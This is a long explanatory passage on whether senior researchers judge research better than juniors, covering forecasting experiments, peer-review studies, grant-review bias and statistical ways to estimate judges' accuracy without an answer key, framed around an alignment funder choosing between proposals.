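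Which measure matters depends on the decision. A company deciding whether a detector catches enough lies to be worth using needs an accurate prediction of how well it performs. A funder choosing between two projects needs only a correct ranking, and a researcher who underestimates every detector by 20 points can still pick the best one.

This doesn't mean the funder could ask undergraduates to rank alignment experiments, because everybody has some experience of what makes people work harder, but few have any with how neural networks represent falsehoods. DellaVigna and Pope give other reasons for caution. Their task was artificial and had less earlier research behind it than some standard experiments, and experts might do better where economic or institutional detail matters. The academics also spent only about 21 minutes on the survey. A researcher who deliberates for weeks or runs a pilot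 study might benefit more from long experience.

### Testing people instead of reading their CVs

One of the 15 versions paid four cents per 100 points. Forecasters could easily estimate its result because they already knew the results for one cent and ten cents. Those who forecast it more accurately also tended to do better on the other 14 versions. For every 100 points closer their forecast was, their errors on the others were about 10 points smaller among academics, 24 among students and 31 among online workers.

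DellaVigna and Pope used this test question, the time each person took and the person's confidence to pick the most promising fifth of each group. The chosen students, most of whom were not PhD students, had individual errors about 15 per cent smaller than the academics'. The average forecast of 20 chosen students was off by 76 points, compared with 81 for 20 chosen online workers and 101 for 20 academics.

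The method failed among the academics. The 20% who looked best did no better than the rest, probably because the academics were so alike. A short test is therefore a good way to find an accurate undergraduate, but the funder is choosing between two trained researchers and would need a longer test. The Good Judgment Project had hundreds of questions, so it could detect smaller differences.

The academics had also predicted who would do well. They expected the 15 most-cited people among them to be more accurate than the rest, but those 15 were less accurate. They expected PhD students to do clearly worse, but the students didn't. They correctly expected to get about 6 of their own 15 forecasts within 100 points of the truth. Burgman and colleagues had found similarly weak links between esteem and accuracy, but hardly anyone had measured this skill before the academics made their guesses.

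### Do the findings hold up elsewhere?

The button-pressing study was a single experiment, and economists have since collected forecasts on a much larger scale. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts for the 100 projects that researchers posted on a public prediction website between 2020 and 2024. They had results for 66 of the projects. Academics were somewhat more accurate than other people, but expertise in a project's field didn't increase accuracy. More confident forecasters were less accurate. As in the button-pressing study, the same people tended to do well across projects.

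The evidence on practice is mixed. A panel of motivated people who forecast repeatedly was more accurate than other forecasters, but repeat forecasters in general were not. Nanda's advice that new researchers should write down predictions and check them may therefore work only for people who study their mistakes. Alternatively, the panel may have attracted people who were already good at forecasting, in which case practice explains less of its accuracy than it seems to.

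DellaVigna and Vivalt also found that forecasters overestimated the size of treatment effects. Anyone who knows this can improve a forecast by shrinking it towards zero. If Ruth and Tomas both expect a new training method to halve how often a model lies, the funder should probably expect a smaller reduction, whichever of them is the better judge.

Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, report the newest large comparison of experts with the public. They asked more than 3,000 German adults whether the government should spend more on schools. One group got no information, another first learned that spending was €7,300 per pupil a year, and a third could click a link to find out. The researchers then asked 127 economics professors and a sample of the public to predict what share of each group would want more spending.

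| Group | Actual share | Professors' forecast | Public's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 77% | 65% | 47% |
| Told the figure | 59% | 49% | 41% |
| Could look it up | 72% | 53% | 40% |

The professors' average forecasts missed by about 14 percentage points and the public's by about 27. The professors also ranked the three items correctly, while the public thought that offering the link would reduce support slightly more than stating the figure. Unlike in the button-pressing study, the experts were better at ranking, but there were only three items and the difference comes from a single mistake.

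The public predicted better than the professors on at least one measure. Offering the link reduced support by 5 points, while the public expected a drop of 7 and the professors a drop of 12. As with Dan, the public's guesses were far too low overall, but the difference between two of them was nearly right.

Among the professors, traits that might mark a better judge made little difference to their forecasts. Education economists gave nearly the same forecasts as everyone else, although only about ten professors had published in that field. Those who felt certain predicted 65 per cent for the group without information, and those who felt uncertain predicted 64 per cent.

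Grewenig and colleagues also asked people how they reached their forecasts. About two thirds of the professors who answered used deduction or knowledge of the subject, while about half of the public relied on gut feeling. Members of the public who reasoned explicitly were more accurate than those who didn't. But professors who relied on gut feeling did as well as their colleagues, predicting 71 per cent for the group without information, compared with 66 per cent for the other professors.

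The public did worse partly because they lacked basic facts. When the researchers told some people that 78 per cent had favoured more spending in a survey the year before, their forecast for the group without information rose from 47 to 53 per cent. Offering one euro for a correct answer raised the forecast from 47 to 50 per cent. Taking part in the experiment before forecasting it made almost no difference. A newcomer to alignment might likewise gain more from a table of earlier detectors' results than from months of working on a detector.

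### Predicting which findings will replicate

A replication repeats an earlier study, usually with different researchers, to see whether the result appears again. Researchers judge all the time whether to believe a published paper, and replications provide a way to check those judgments.

Evans and colleagues reviewed 104 papers that collected forecasts of research results from more than 41,000 people in total. When groups estimated the chance that a finding would replicate, their average survey answers had a correlation of 0.47 with the outcomes. Prediction market prices did slightly better, at 0.54. The survey answers account for about 22 per cent of the variation in outcomes, so groups can often tell solid findings from weak ones but make many mistakes.

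These figures describe whole groups, so they show that the skill exists but not who has more of it. They are still useful to the funder. Suppose the case for a new detector rests on five published findings and the funder can afford to repeat one. Asking a dozen researchers which finding they trust least is a cheap way to choose, and the funder doesn't need to know which of them is the best judge.

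### Predicting which AI method will win

Economists' forecasts are only indirect evidence about people who judge AI research. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested AI researchers directly in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, removed the results, and asked which method had done better on most benchmarks. A typical question was which of two ways of getting a language model to ignore its safety training succeeded more often.

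Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, judged 45 pairs on five topics, including alignment. Each topic had a panel of five, most of whom had published on it, and they spent about nine minutes on each pair. The panels' majority votes were right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9 per cent, about what guessing would achieve.

With so few pairs, the result is imprecise. The standard error is the square root of 0.489 × 0.511 / 45, or about 7.5 percentage points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the panels' true accuracy is about 34 to 63 per cent. This rules out panels that are right 80 per cent of the time, but not panels with a modest, useful skill.

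Wen and colleagues also picked the best of the five researchers on each topic, and these were right on 60 per cent of pairs. But they were picked by their scores on the same questions, which rewards luck. If five people tossed coins to answer nine questions, the average number per topic, the best of the five would get about 69 per cent right on average. The proper comparison is somewhat lower than 69, because the researchers' answers, unlike coin tosses, weren't independent. Even so, 60 per cent gives no reason to think that the best researcher on each topic was more than lucky.

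Their agreement is also weaker than it sounds. Individuals agreed with their panel's majority 75 per cent of the time, but each person's own vote counts towards that majority. If all five members of a panel voted by coin toss, each would agree with the majority 69 per cent of the time (the chance that at least two of the other four vote the same way, 11/16).

The 25 researchers had between two and 90 papers, and between 14 and more than 14,000 citations. Wen and colleagues don't report accuracy by seniority, and they had too little data to say much about it. Splitting the researchers into a senior and a junior half would leave about 111 judgments in each, too few to reliably detect even a gap between 65 and 50 per cent accuracy.

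Wen and colleagues also trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to answer the same questions, using 6,000 older pairs, and let it search the literature. It was right on 77 per cent of 1,585 newer pairs, up from about 52 per cent before training. On the 45 pairs that the researchers judged, it got 29 right and the panels got 22, a gap that could be luck. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar result with a much smaller model, which was right 77.1 per cent of the time after training on more than 10,000 pairs. GPT-5, without that training, was right 61.1 per cent of the time. The paper's main test used ideas from the same years as the training data, which makes it easier than forecasting the future.

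These systems suggest that descriptions of methods contain cues to which one will perform better, so this part of AI research looks like what Kahneman and Klein call a valid environment. People may predict badly because they see too few outcomes. A researcher who ran three projects a year and compared ten pairs of methods in each would need 200 years to see 6,000 results. Reading papers is faster, but readers usually learn the result along with the method, so they don't find out whether they would have predicted it.

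The cues may not be ones a good judge would use, though. Researchers seldom publish a new method that loses to older ones, so a system could score well by picking the newer method. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer method had won. Most of the hundreds of other possible shortcuts they tested also made little difference, but they accept that some may remain. On 33 pairs from unpublished projects, which nobody had selected for success, the system was right 64 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of about 16 points.

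### Choosing experiments as well as predicting them

All these tests measure one-off forecasts. Researchers normally run an experiment, look at the result and decide what to try next, and experience may help more with that process than with a single forecast.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this skill in AI models and 24 human experts on eight open-ended AI research problems. They compared people and models by how much computing power their experiments needed to reach the same score. If Ruth reached a given score after 300 hours of computing and Tomas needed 450, Ruth would have 1.5 times his experimental taste. This measure is useful to a funder because it puts a monetary value on judgment.

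According to Jaffe and Sherburn, the efficiency of the best AI models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, with a plausible range of 1.7 to 5 months. Between 2023 and December 2025, it doubled about every 14 months.

The human results served as a baseline for the models, and the test's design makes them poor evidence about seniority. At least two experts attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn kept only the best attempt. That gives a fair idea of what a strong researcher can do, but the best of a few attempts depends on luck as well as skill, as it did in the study by Wen and colleagues. With 24 experts spread over eight tasks, a difference between the more and less experienced ones would have to be very large to stand out from individual variation.

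The same method could compare senior and junior researchers if many more of them attempted each task. But it would still start from a fixed problem, and Ruth and Tomas disagree about which problem to work on. Funders usually settle such disagreements by asking reviewers to rate the pitches.

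## Whether senior reviewers judge papers and proposals better

Some journals, conferences and funders score their reviewers, and researchers have used these scores to study whether senior people write better reviews. The scores usually come from an editor who has read the review but has no known correct answer to compare it with.

### What editors think of senior reviewers

At the journal *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, an editor scores each review from 1 to 5. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, asked 306 of the journal's regular reviewers about their careers and compared the answers with the scores that 32 editors had given 2,856 of their reviews. On average, the reviewers had finished their hospital training almost 16 years earlier, and 61 per cent were associate or full professors.

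Academic rank did not predict the scores, and neither did training in critical appraisal or having led a funded project. Reviewers within ten years of finishing their training had 1.66 times the odds of writing an acceptable review, before adjustment for their other characteristics. After adjustment, the reviewers who did better were those who had reviewed grants, sat on an editorial board or worked in a university hospital. But even all the characteristics together predicted quality barely better than chance. Given one acceptable review and one unacceptable one, the statistical model would pick out the acceptable one 52 per cent of the time.

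The journal stops using people who regularly write poor reviews, so only 7 per cent of the reviews were unsatisfactory. The remaining reviewers may differ too little in quality for rank to predict much.

Callaham and Tercier found four earlier studies of the question. In 1998 Black and colleagues studied reviews of 420 manuscripts at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. Four editors scored the reviews. Younger reviewers and those trained in epidemiology or statistics wrote better reviews, but these traits explained only 2 per cent of the variation in quality. Academic appointments, publications and editorial board membership made no difference. At the *Journal of Clinical Investigation*, Stossel found that reviewers with high rank and a reputation as leaders wrote the smallest share of good reviews and refused the most requests to review.

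In a later study, Callaham and McCulloch (2011) analysed nearly 15,000 reviews by about 1,500 people over 14 years at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Davis (2011) reports in *That Certain Age* that the score editors gave the average reviewer fell by 0.04 points a year. The journal's overall standard stayed the same because new recruits scored higher than the people they replaced. According to Times Higher Education's *Time and experience are no friends of peer review*, 92 per cent of reviewers got worse even after the researchers corrected for how strictly each editor marked.

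The decline was real but slow. Retraction Watch's *Do peer reviewers get worse with experience* (2010) quotes the paper's estimate that the average reviewer would take 12.5 years to lose half a point, the smallest change that matters to an editor. At that rate, Ruth's score would fall by a tenth of a point over her extra two and a half years.

Some of the decline could be regression to the mean, because the journal gave more work to reviewers who had scored well, partly by luck. But that effect should appear in the first few years, and the rate of decline was unrelated to how long reviewers had served.

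### Why an editor's score is not an answer key

Callaham, who was also the journal's editor in chief, wrote in a comment on the Retraction Watch article that he thought the main problem was motivation. He still reviewed occasionally, but no longer wanted to explain all his concerns in as much detail as he once had, and many manuscripts now fell into categories he recognised at once.

If he is right, the scores partly measure effort. One reader of Davis's article pointed out that a brilliant senior researcher who glances at a paper and correctly says to reject it would get a bad score for not helping the author. Other scientists commented on Retraction Watch that professors often pass reviews to their students and postdocs. Callaham agreed and said reviewers rarely asked the journal's permission to do this. So junior researchers probably wrote some of the reviews credited to senior ones.

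Editors also score reviews when they decide on the paper, before anyone knows whether its findings will hold up. A thorough, well-organised review that misses a fatal flaw can earn a 4 if the editor and the other reviewers missed it too.

One way to test reviewers is to plant known errors in a paper. Pannell Discussions' *Reviewing journal articles* quotes an account of how the *BMJ* put eight errors into a 600-word study and sent it to about 300 reviewers. The median reviewer found two, and a fifth of the reviewers found none. Breaking such results down by years of experience would show directly whether senior reviewers are better at finding errors.

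Training hasn't helped much either. *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality* reports that neither written feedback nor workshops had improved reviews in earlier attempts at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Another journal's self-teaching package helped reviewers find slightly more errors, but the gain had disappeared six months later.

Since nothing on a CV predicted good reviews, Callaham and Tercier concluded that journals should score every review and keep monitoring reviewers. In *Training and Experience of Peer Reviewers*, a letter about their paper, García-Doval (2007) asked whether one good review predicts another. The 14-year data suggest that it does to some extent. The scores of above-average reviewers declined about half as fast as those of below-average reviewers, so the differences between reviewers seem to last.

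### Novices at a machine learning conference

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received about 5,000 papers in 2020 and needed more reviewers. Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues tried recruiting beginners by testing them, as they report in *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (2020). They asked master's and junior PhD students, mostly at five leading US universities, to review one unpublished paper each, and 134 did. The papers' authors and the research team then judged the reviews without seeing the students' publication records or reviewing experience. The research team invited the 52 students who had written the best reviews to review for ICML. Only 12 per cent of the 52 met the conference's usual requirements for volunteers, which were two papers at leading conferences and some reviewing experience.

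At the real conference, senior researchers called meta-reviewers, who each oversaw about 20 papers, scored the reviews. A review got 1 if it failed to meet expectations, 2 if it met them and 3 if it exceeded them. The meta-reviewers didn't know which reviewers were novices. The novices' reviews averaged 2.26 and the other reviewers' averaged 2.08.

This doesn't show that inexperienced people are generally better reviewers. The novices had passed a test and could ask a senior researcher questions. They reviewed three papers each, while the other reviewers averaged 5.4, and their papers suited their interests better. The conference never defined quality, and the novices' reviews were two thirds longer, which may have impressed a busy meta-reviewer. The novices may also have tried harder because reviewing was new to them. Stelmakh and colleagues mention that first-time reviewers at NeurIPS 2020,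 another large machine learning conference, also seemed to write better reviews than returning ones, although the gap was smaller.

The conference's ordinary reviewers provide a fairer comparison by seniority. The organisers had invited about two thirds of them, who were more senior on average, and the rest were volunteers, mostly early in their careers. The invited reviewers averaged 2.11 and the volunteers 2.02, a gap too large to be chance with more than 11,000 scores. However, the organisers had invited some people because they reviewed well for another conference the year before. So the students and some of the invited reviewers had already shown they could review, while the volunteers had only needed to meet requirements for their CVs.

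Stelmakh and colleagues suggest that conferences could have junior reviewers check technical details, such as proofs, and senior reviewers judge broader questions, such as impact. They consider senior expertise extremely important for the broader questions, but their experiment didn't test whether senior reviewers judge them better.

### Editors and junior researchers judge the same ideas

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, come closer to testing this. They sorted 19 management journals into four tiers of prestige and took 120 articles, 30 from each tier. They reduced each article to a short pitch that gave the research question and the theory behind it, but not the methods, results, authors or journal. People then read the pitches and guessed the tiers. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

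One panel had 48 current editors and editorial board members of leading management journals, and the other had 174 junior researchers, mainly doctoral students and postdocs.

| | Editors and board members | Junior researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings per pitch | 3.2 | 21.1 |
| Average accuracy of individuals | 36.2% | 31.7% |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 41.6% | 40.8% |
| Majority vote with panels of equal size | 41.6% | 36.1% |

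The individual editors were 4.5 points more accurate than the juniors. The two groups' majority votes were almost equally accurate, but the juniors had nearly seven times as many votes on each pitch. When Gong and colleagues repeatedly drew junior panels as small as the editors' panels, the juniors' majority was right only 36.1 per cent of the time on average. All the majority figures leave out tied pitches. So the editors were probably somewhat better, and the large junior panel made up most of the difference by voting.

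The gap between individual editors and juniors is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 point in the juniors' favour to 10 points in the editors' favour if we treat the ratings as independent. Gong and colleagues made the comparison slightly easier for the juniors by dropping those who spent less than a minute per pitch but keeping every editor. The editors took about two minutes per pitch and the juniors about three, so the editors' lead doesn't come from working longer.

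The editors' accuracy was unrelated to their career stage, which ranged from assistant professor to endowed chair. It was also unrelated to their confidence and their familiarity with the topic.

Seniority helped between the panels but not within one of them, possibly because people acquire most of the skill before they join an editorial board, or because journals appoint people who already have it. In either case, an assistant professor on a board and a professor with an endowed chair would be about equally good, and both would be better than the average doctoral student.

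Another explanation is that accuracy keeps rising with seniority among editors, but the study was too small to show it. Each editor rated only eight pitches on average. Twenty-four editors were full professors or held endowed chairs, and 22 were assistant or associate professors. With so few ratings, a comparison of the two groups would reliably detect a gap of about 14 points but would probably miss a gap of 4.5 points, the difference between the panels. The data aren't sufficient to distinguish between these explanations.

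One of the 48 editors got all eight pitches right. If every editor had a 36 per cent chance of being right on each pitch, the chance of any of them doing this would be only about 1 per cent. That editor may have been unusually good, or may have recognised some of the articles.

### What journal tier leaves out

Gong and colleagues call journal tier a proxy for the field's evaluation, not a measure of true quality. The opinions of the study's raters can't change it, which is an advantage over an editor's score. But it still reflects the opinions of the editors and reviewers who accepted each article and the scholars who ranked the journals.

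Journals also accept articles partly for their methods, results and writing, which the raters never saw, so even a perfect judge of ideas would get many tiers wrong. For example, an article with a good question may end up in a low-tier journal because the study was badly designed.

All 120 ideas also led to published articles, so the raters never had to recognise an idea that would fail completely, which is much of what a funder needs from a reviewer.

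The editors may also have done better because they know what journals tend to accept. In Goldman's terms, where an idea will appear is a secondary question about the field, not a primary one. Editors should be good at answering it because they help decide the answer, but that doesn't mean they can tell which theories of management are true or which findings would help someone run a company.

The scoring also gave a rater who put a top-tier pitch in the second tier no more credit than one who put it in the bottom tier. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the editors scored only 0.047 for agreement on exact tiers, but 0.307 on a measure that gives credit for near misses. Editors seem to share a rough sense of which ideas are stronger, but disagree about where one tier ends and the next begins.

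Gong and colleagues also trained language models on 4,479 other management pitches labelled with their tiers. The best of these got 59.2 per cent right, so the pitches contained far more clues to the tier than either panel used.

The clues also change over time. A model that Gong and colleagues trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 got 46.7 per cent of pitches right, compared with 58.3 per cent for the same kind of model trained on recent articles. The older model put too many pitches in the top tier because competition for places in the best journals had increased. An editor whose taste formed in 2017 might make the same mistake.

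### Closeness to the topic

Reviewers also differ in how close their own research is to the work they judge, which is separate from their rank. If Tomas has spent his six months on lie detectors, he is closer to the detector proposal than a professor who has spent twenty years on other parts of machine learning.

A reviewer who is close to an applicant probably knows more about the proposal and may also want it to succeed. Danielle Li (2017) measured both effects in review panels at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*. According to the American Economic Association's summary, Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work.

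Li also needed to know how good the rejected applications were. NIH applicants usually have preliminary data, which they can publish whether or not they win the grant. Love explains in *When the Experts Are Biased* that Li judged applications by the publications from this early work and their citations. This is a clever way to assess rejected projects, which never run, but it measures the beginning of a project and not what the full grant would have produced.

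Li found that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about applications in their own area. In a 2012 draft, each permanent panel member who was close to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3 per cent. But close reviewers were slightly better at predicting which work people would cite. Li concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias, so replacing close reviewers with impartial ones could lower the quality of funded research.

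A funder can correct a reviewer's steady bias, as with Ben's badly calibrated forecasts. For example, the funder could subtract half a point from every score the reviewer gives in their own area. But the funder can't supply the knowledge that an impartial reviewer lacks.

However, measuring reviewers' judgment by citations may make close reviewers look better than they are, because a reviewer who belongs to the group that will later cite the work can more easily predict what that group will like.

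### Specialists as harsher judges

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, found that reviewers were harsher on proposals closer to their own expertise. A US medical school was giving out grants for research on endocrine disease, and the team randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers at the school. The reviewers worked alone, didn't know who had written the proposals, and scored each from 1 to 10 for its likely impact.

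Boudreau and colleagues assigned proposals to reviewers at random and found that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. The closest reviewers scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant ones did. Because the assignment was random, the closest reviewers can't have received worse proposals. Ranking the proposals by their closest reviewers' scores instead of everyone's moved the average proposal by about 32 places out of 150.

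They think that specialists notice more problems. The effect grew steadily with closeness, with no jump among the nearest reviewers, which counts against the idea that specialists were marking down their direct rivals. But nobody knows how good the proposals were, so the specialists could have been right to be harsh or given too much weight to small flaws.

The results seem to contradict Li's, but the settings differ. NIH reviewers know who the applicants are and discuss the proposals in a committee, where a close reviewer can argue for a colleague or for the importance of the field. The medical school's reviewers did not know the applicants' names and did not discuss the proposals with each other.

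Boudreau and colleagues also found that a little novelty raised a proposal's score, but the most novel fifth of proposals got lower scores. They measured novelty by how many pairs of a proposal's keywords had never appeared together in the biomedical literature. This result is less secure than the one about closeness, since nobody can assign novelty at random. It also depends on adjusting for other features of the proposals, such as topic and the author's publications. Without adjustment, the novelty penalty was small and could have been chance. Boudreau and colleagues also can't rule out that very novel projects really are worse on average.

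Half of the researchers they invited were senior and half junior, so they could check whether seniority changed the effect of closeness. They found no significant difference, but the estimate is imprecise. Senior specialists' tendency to be harsher could have been anywhere from zero to 1.5 times that of junior specialists.

Specialists who score proposals harshly may still be willing to fund contested ones. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) gave experienced biomedical researchers summaries of real projects with invented panel scores and asked which they would fund first. Among equally well-scored projects, the researchers on average preferred those with more divided scores. This preference was stronger among researchers whose own work was closer to the project.

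An alignment funder might reasonably send the detector proposal to detector specialists and the evasion proposal to generalists. If blind reviewers in alignment behave like those at the medical school, the detector proposal would score up to a point lower for reasons unrelated to its quality. Giving both proposals the same mix of close and distant reviewers would avoid this. The funder could also look at how much the reviewers disagree, as well as the average score.

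### The entry step and the slope in reviewing

None of these studies included people without research training, so none directly compares their judgment with that of junior researchers. The nearest evidence is that junior management researchers were about 7 points better than chance, but we don't know how well members of the public would have done.

The ICML experiment suggests that some people can quickly become competent reviewers of finished papers. Most of the 52 students had never reviewed for anyone, yet senior researchers rated their reviews above the conference average. Tomas could plausibly be as good a reviewer as Ruth after six months. But those students were the top 39 per cent of those who took the test, so the funder would have to test Tomas too.

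After the entry step, the quality of judgment changes little with seniority in any of these studies, and the direction varies. Scores at the medical journal fell slightly with experience, though much of the fall may be due to reviewers putting in less effort. Invited reviewers at ICML did slightly better than the more junior volunteers. On the management pitches, the only task here that involved choosing between ideas, editors were a few points ahead of junior researchers. If an editor and a junior researcher judge the same pitch and exactly one of them is right, it would be the editor about 55 per cent of the time, assuming their errors are independent.

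Even that small advantage may not apply to Ruth. Editors and board members have usually spent many years in their fields, and with three years of experience she would have more in common with the doctoral students and postdocs on the junior panel. The study also suggests that small junior panels could do the job without editors. With about three votes on each pitch, these panels were right 36.1 per cent of the time when they reached a majority, compared with 36.2 per cent for a single editor.

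## Measuring judgment when there is no answer key

Gong and colleagues could at least score their editors against journal tiers. A funder who wants to score Ruth and Tomas on alignment proposals doesn't have even that benchmark, but can still learn something from their answers, because good judges could not produce certain patterns of answers.

### What disagreement proves

Suppose Ruth gives a 90 per cent chance that the lie detector will still work on a model ten times larger, and Tomas gives 10 per cent. Nobody has run the experiment. The Brier score is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so if the detector works, Ruth scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and Tomas scores (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81. If it fails, they swap scores, so their average is 0.41 either way. Two people who both said 50 per cent would average 0.25.

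So the funder knows before the experiment that Ruth and Tomas will do worse on average than two people who admit they have no idea, but doesn't know which of them is responsible.

The same sum works for any two forecasts:

average score = score of their mean forecast + (half the gap between them)²

Here the average squared error is 0.25 + 0.4², or 0.41. The last term doesn't depend on what happens, so the mean of two differing forecasts always has a lower squared error than a forecast picked at random has on average. If Ruth said 90 and Tomas said 50, the mean would be better by 0.2², or 0.04. In a larger group the last term is the variance of the forecasts. So if a field's senior members cluster near 10 and 90 per cent, they can't be accurate on average, although half of them may be excellent.

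This argument is weak when everybody gives low probabilities. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of extinction risk from AI was 3 per cent and the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent. That eightfold difference could easily change what a government does, but half the gap is only 1.3 percentage points, or about 0.0002 when squared.

### Agreement on yes-or-no questions

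Suppose Ruth and Tomas each pick the better proposal in each of 100 pairs, and agree on 53. The figure is realistic, since Baig and colleagues estimated that experienced safety researchers agreed 53 per cent of the time before discussing the proposals.

If one proposal in each pair is better, two judges who compare the same 100 pairs and disagree on 47 must make at least 47 mistakes in their 200 judgments. Their average accuracy therefore can't be above 76.5 per cent. A funder who needs two judges who are each right 80 per cent of the time can reject these two without knowing any of the correct answers. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) applies similar logic to AI models that grade other models' work. The method computes every set of accuracies consistent with the judges' answers, including those in which the judges make the same mistakes.

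We need an assumption to say more. Suppose their errors are independent, so that knowing Ruth got a pair wrong tells us nothing about whether Tomas did. If Ruth is right with probability p and Tomas with probability q, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

a = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives

2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Ruth's edge, defined as 2p − 1, is the share of questions she gets right minus the share she gets wrong. It is 0 for someone who tosses a coin and 1 for someone who is never wrong. By the formula, two judges' edges multiply to give 2a − 1, which is 0.06 for 53 per cent agreement, and many different pairs of edges have that product.

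| If one judge is right | the other is right |
|---|---|
| 62% | 62% |
| 70% | 57.5% |
| 80% | 55% |
| 90% | 54% |
| 100% | 53% |

At least one of the two is right no more than about 62 per cent of the time. Agreement can't show whether they are equally mediocre or one is excellent and the other is nearly guessing. Both could even be worse than chance, since two negative edges over chance also multiply to a positive number.

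The estimate from Baig and colleagues is for a group, not a single pair. In a large group with independent errors, the average product of two people's edges is the square of the average edge, so the researchers' average accuracy would be about 62 per cent however much their skill varied. For example, if a quarter of them were right 90 per cent of the time, the rest would average 53 per cent.

### Adding a third judge

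Three judges are enough to calculate each judge's accuracy without an answer key, because they give three pairwise agreement rates for three unknown accuracies. Two judges give only one agreement rate for two unknowns.

Suppose Ruth and Tomas agree on 74 per cent of pairs, Ruth and a third judge, Eva, agree on 58 per cent, and Tomas and Eva agree on 56 per cent. The products of their edges are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the two products that include Ruth and dividing by the one that doesn't leaves the square of Ruth's edge:

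0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64

The funder can now rank the three judges without an answer key. Ruth's edge is 0.8, so she is right 90 per cent of the time. Tomas's edge is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6, so he is right 80 per cent of the time. Eva's edge is 0.16 / 0.8 = 0.2, so she is right 60 per cent of the time.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, use this calculation to train machine learning systems on labels from several unreliable sources. They have to assume that the sources are better than chance on average, because accuracies of 10, 20 and 40 per cent would produce the same three agreement rates as accuracies of 90, 80 and 60 per cent.

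Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, had published a more general method, which handles questions with more than two possible answers and judges who make one kind of mistake more often than another. It starts with provisional answers, such as the majority's, and estimates each judge's error rates against them. It then uses those rates to revise the answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. In one of their examples, five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery.

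The estimates can be very imprecise. With 100 pairs, the standard error of an agreement rate is about 5 points. If Tomas and Eva had agreed on 53 pairs instead of 56, a difference chance could easily produce, the formula would put Ruth's accuracy at 107 per cent. The estimates are least precise when judges are near chance, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. If three researchers all agreed with each other about 53 per cent of the time, the funder would need roughly 10,000 pairs to estimate each product of edges to within 0.01.

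Medical data show the same problem. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) describes three experienced readers who examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills for thickening of the lining around the lungs. The method estimated that the second reader missed 36 per cent of true cases and the other two 24 and 25 per cent. But only about 5 per cent of the men had the condition, and the standard error on the second reader's figure was 17 percentage points.

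### When judges share a school of thought

Walter and Irwig give three possible explanations for the second reader's poor result. The reader may have been less accurate or used a different standard for what counts as thickening, or the other two readers may have made the same mistakes as each other. They warn that clinicians with similar training tend to misclassify the same patients, so an independent colleague can look unskilled just for disagreeing with them.

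The error can be large. Suppose Ruth is right 80 per cent of the time. Eva and Frank are each right 60 per cent of the time, but they learned alignment from the same mentor and agree with each other on 90 per cent of pairs. Ruth agrees with each of them on 56 per cent. The three-judge formula puts Eva and Frank at 95 per cent accuracy and Ruth at 57 per cent, which ranks the best judge last. Collecting more pairs would not correct the ranking and would make it look more certain.

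A fourth judge lets the funder partly check whether the judges' errors are independent. Four judges have six pairwise agreement rates but only four accuracies, so the funder can test whether one set of accuracies fits all six rates. Walter and Irwig caution that such a test may often miss a real dependence. If the four judges are two pairs from rival schools, the funder will see that they agree within each school but not across schools, as Kuhn's electricians did, and won't learn which school is right.

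Researchers have measured shared errors most carefully in AI models, which they can give thousands of questions that people have already answered. The nine models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) were all wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. The calculation behind that figure is simple:

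independent judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. In that panel r was 0.39, so 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) comes to about 2.2. Adding judges hardly helps, because with that correlation even a thousand of them would be worth fewer than 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a lower correlation of about 0.21 among ten other models, which makes them worth 3.5 independent judges even when all ten agree. Models from different companies and with different instructions still shared errors.

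Alignment researchers argue with each other in public, so they may share fewer errors than these models do. But the same formula applies to a school of thought whose members learned from the same people, and ten of their judgments could easily carry only as much information as two or three independent ones.

Besides shared training, differences in difficulty between items can make errors coincide, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out. Suppose every researcher can see which proposal is better in the same 6 pairs out of 100, and guesses at random on the rest. Each of them is right 53 per cent of the time, and any two of them agree 53 per cent of the time. Estimating their accuracy from that agreement rate, on the assumption that their errors are independent, would give 62 per cent.

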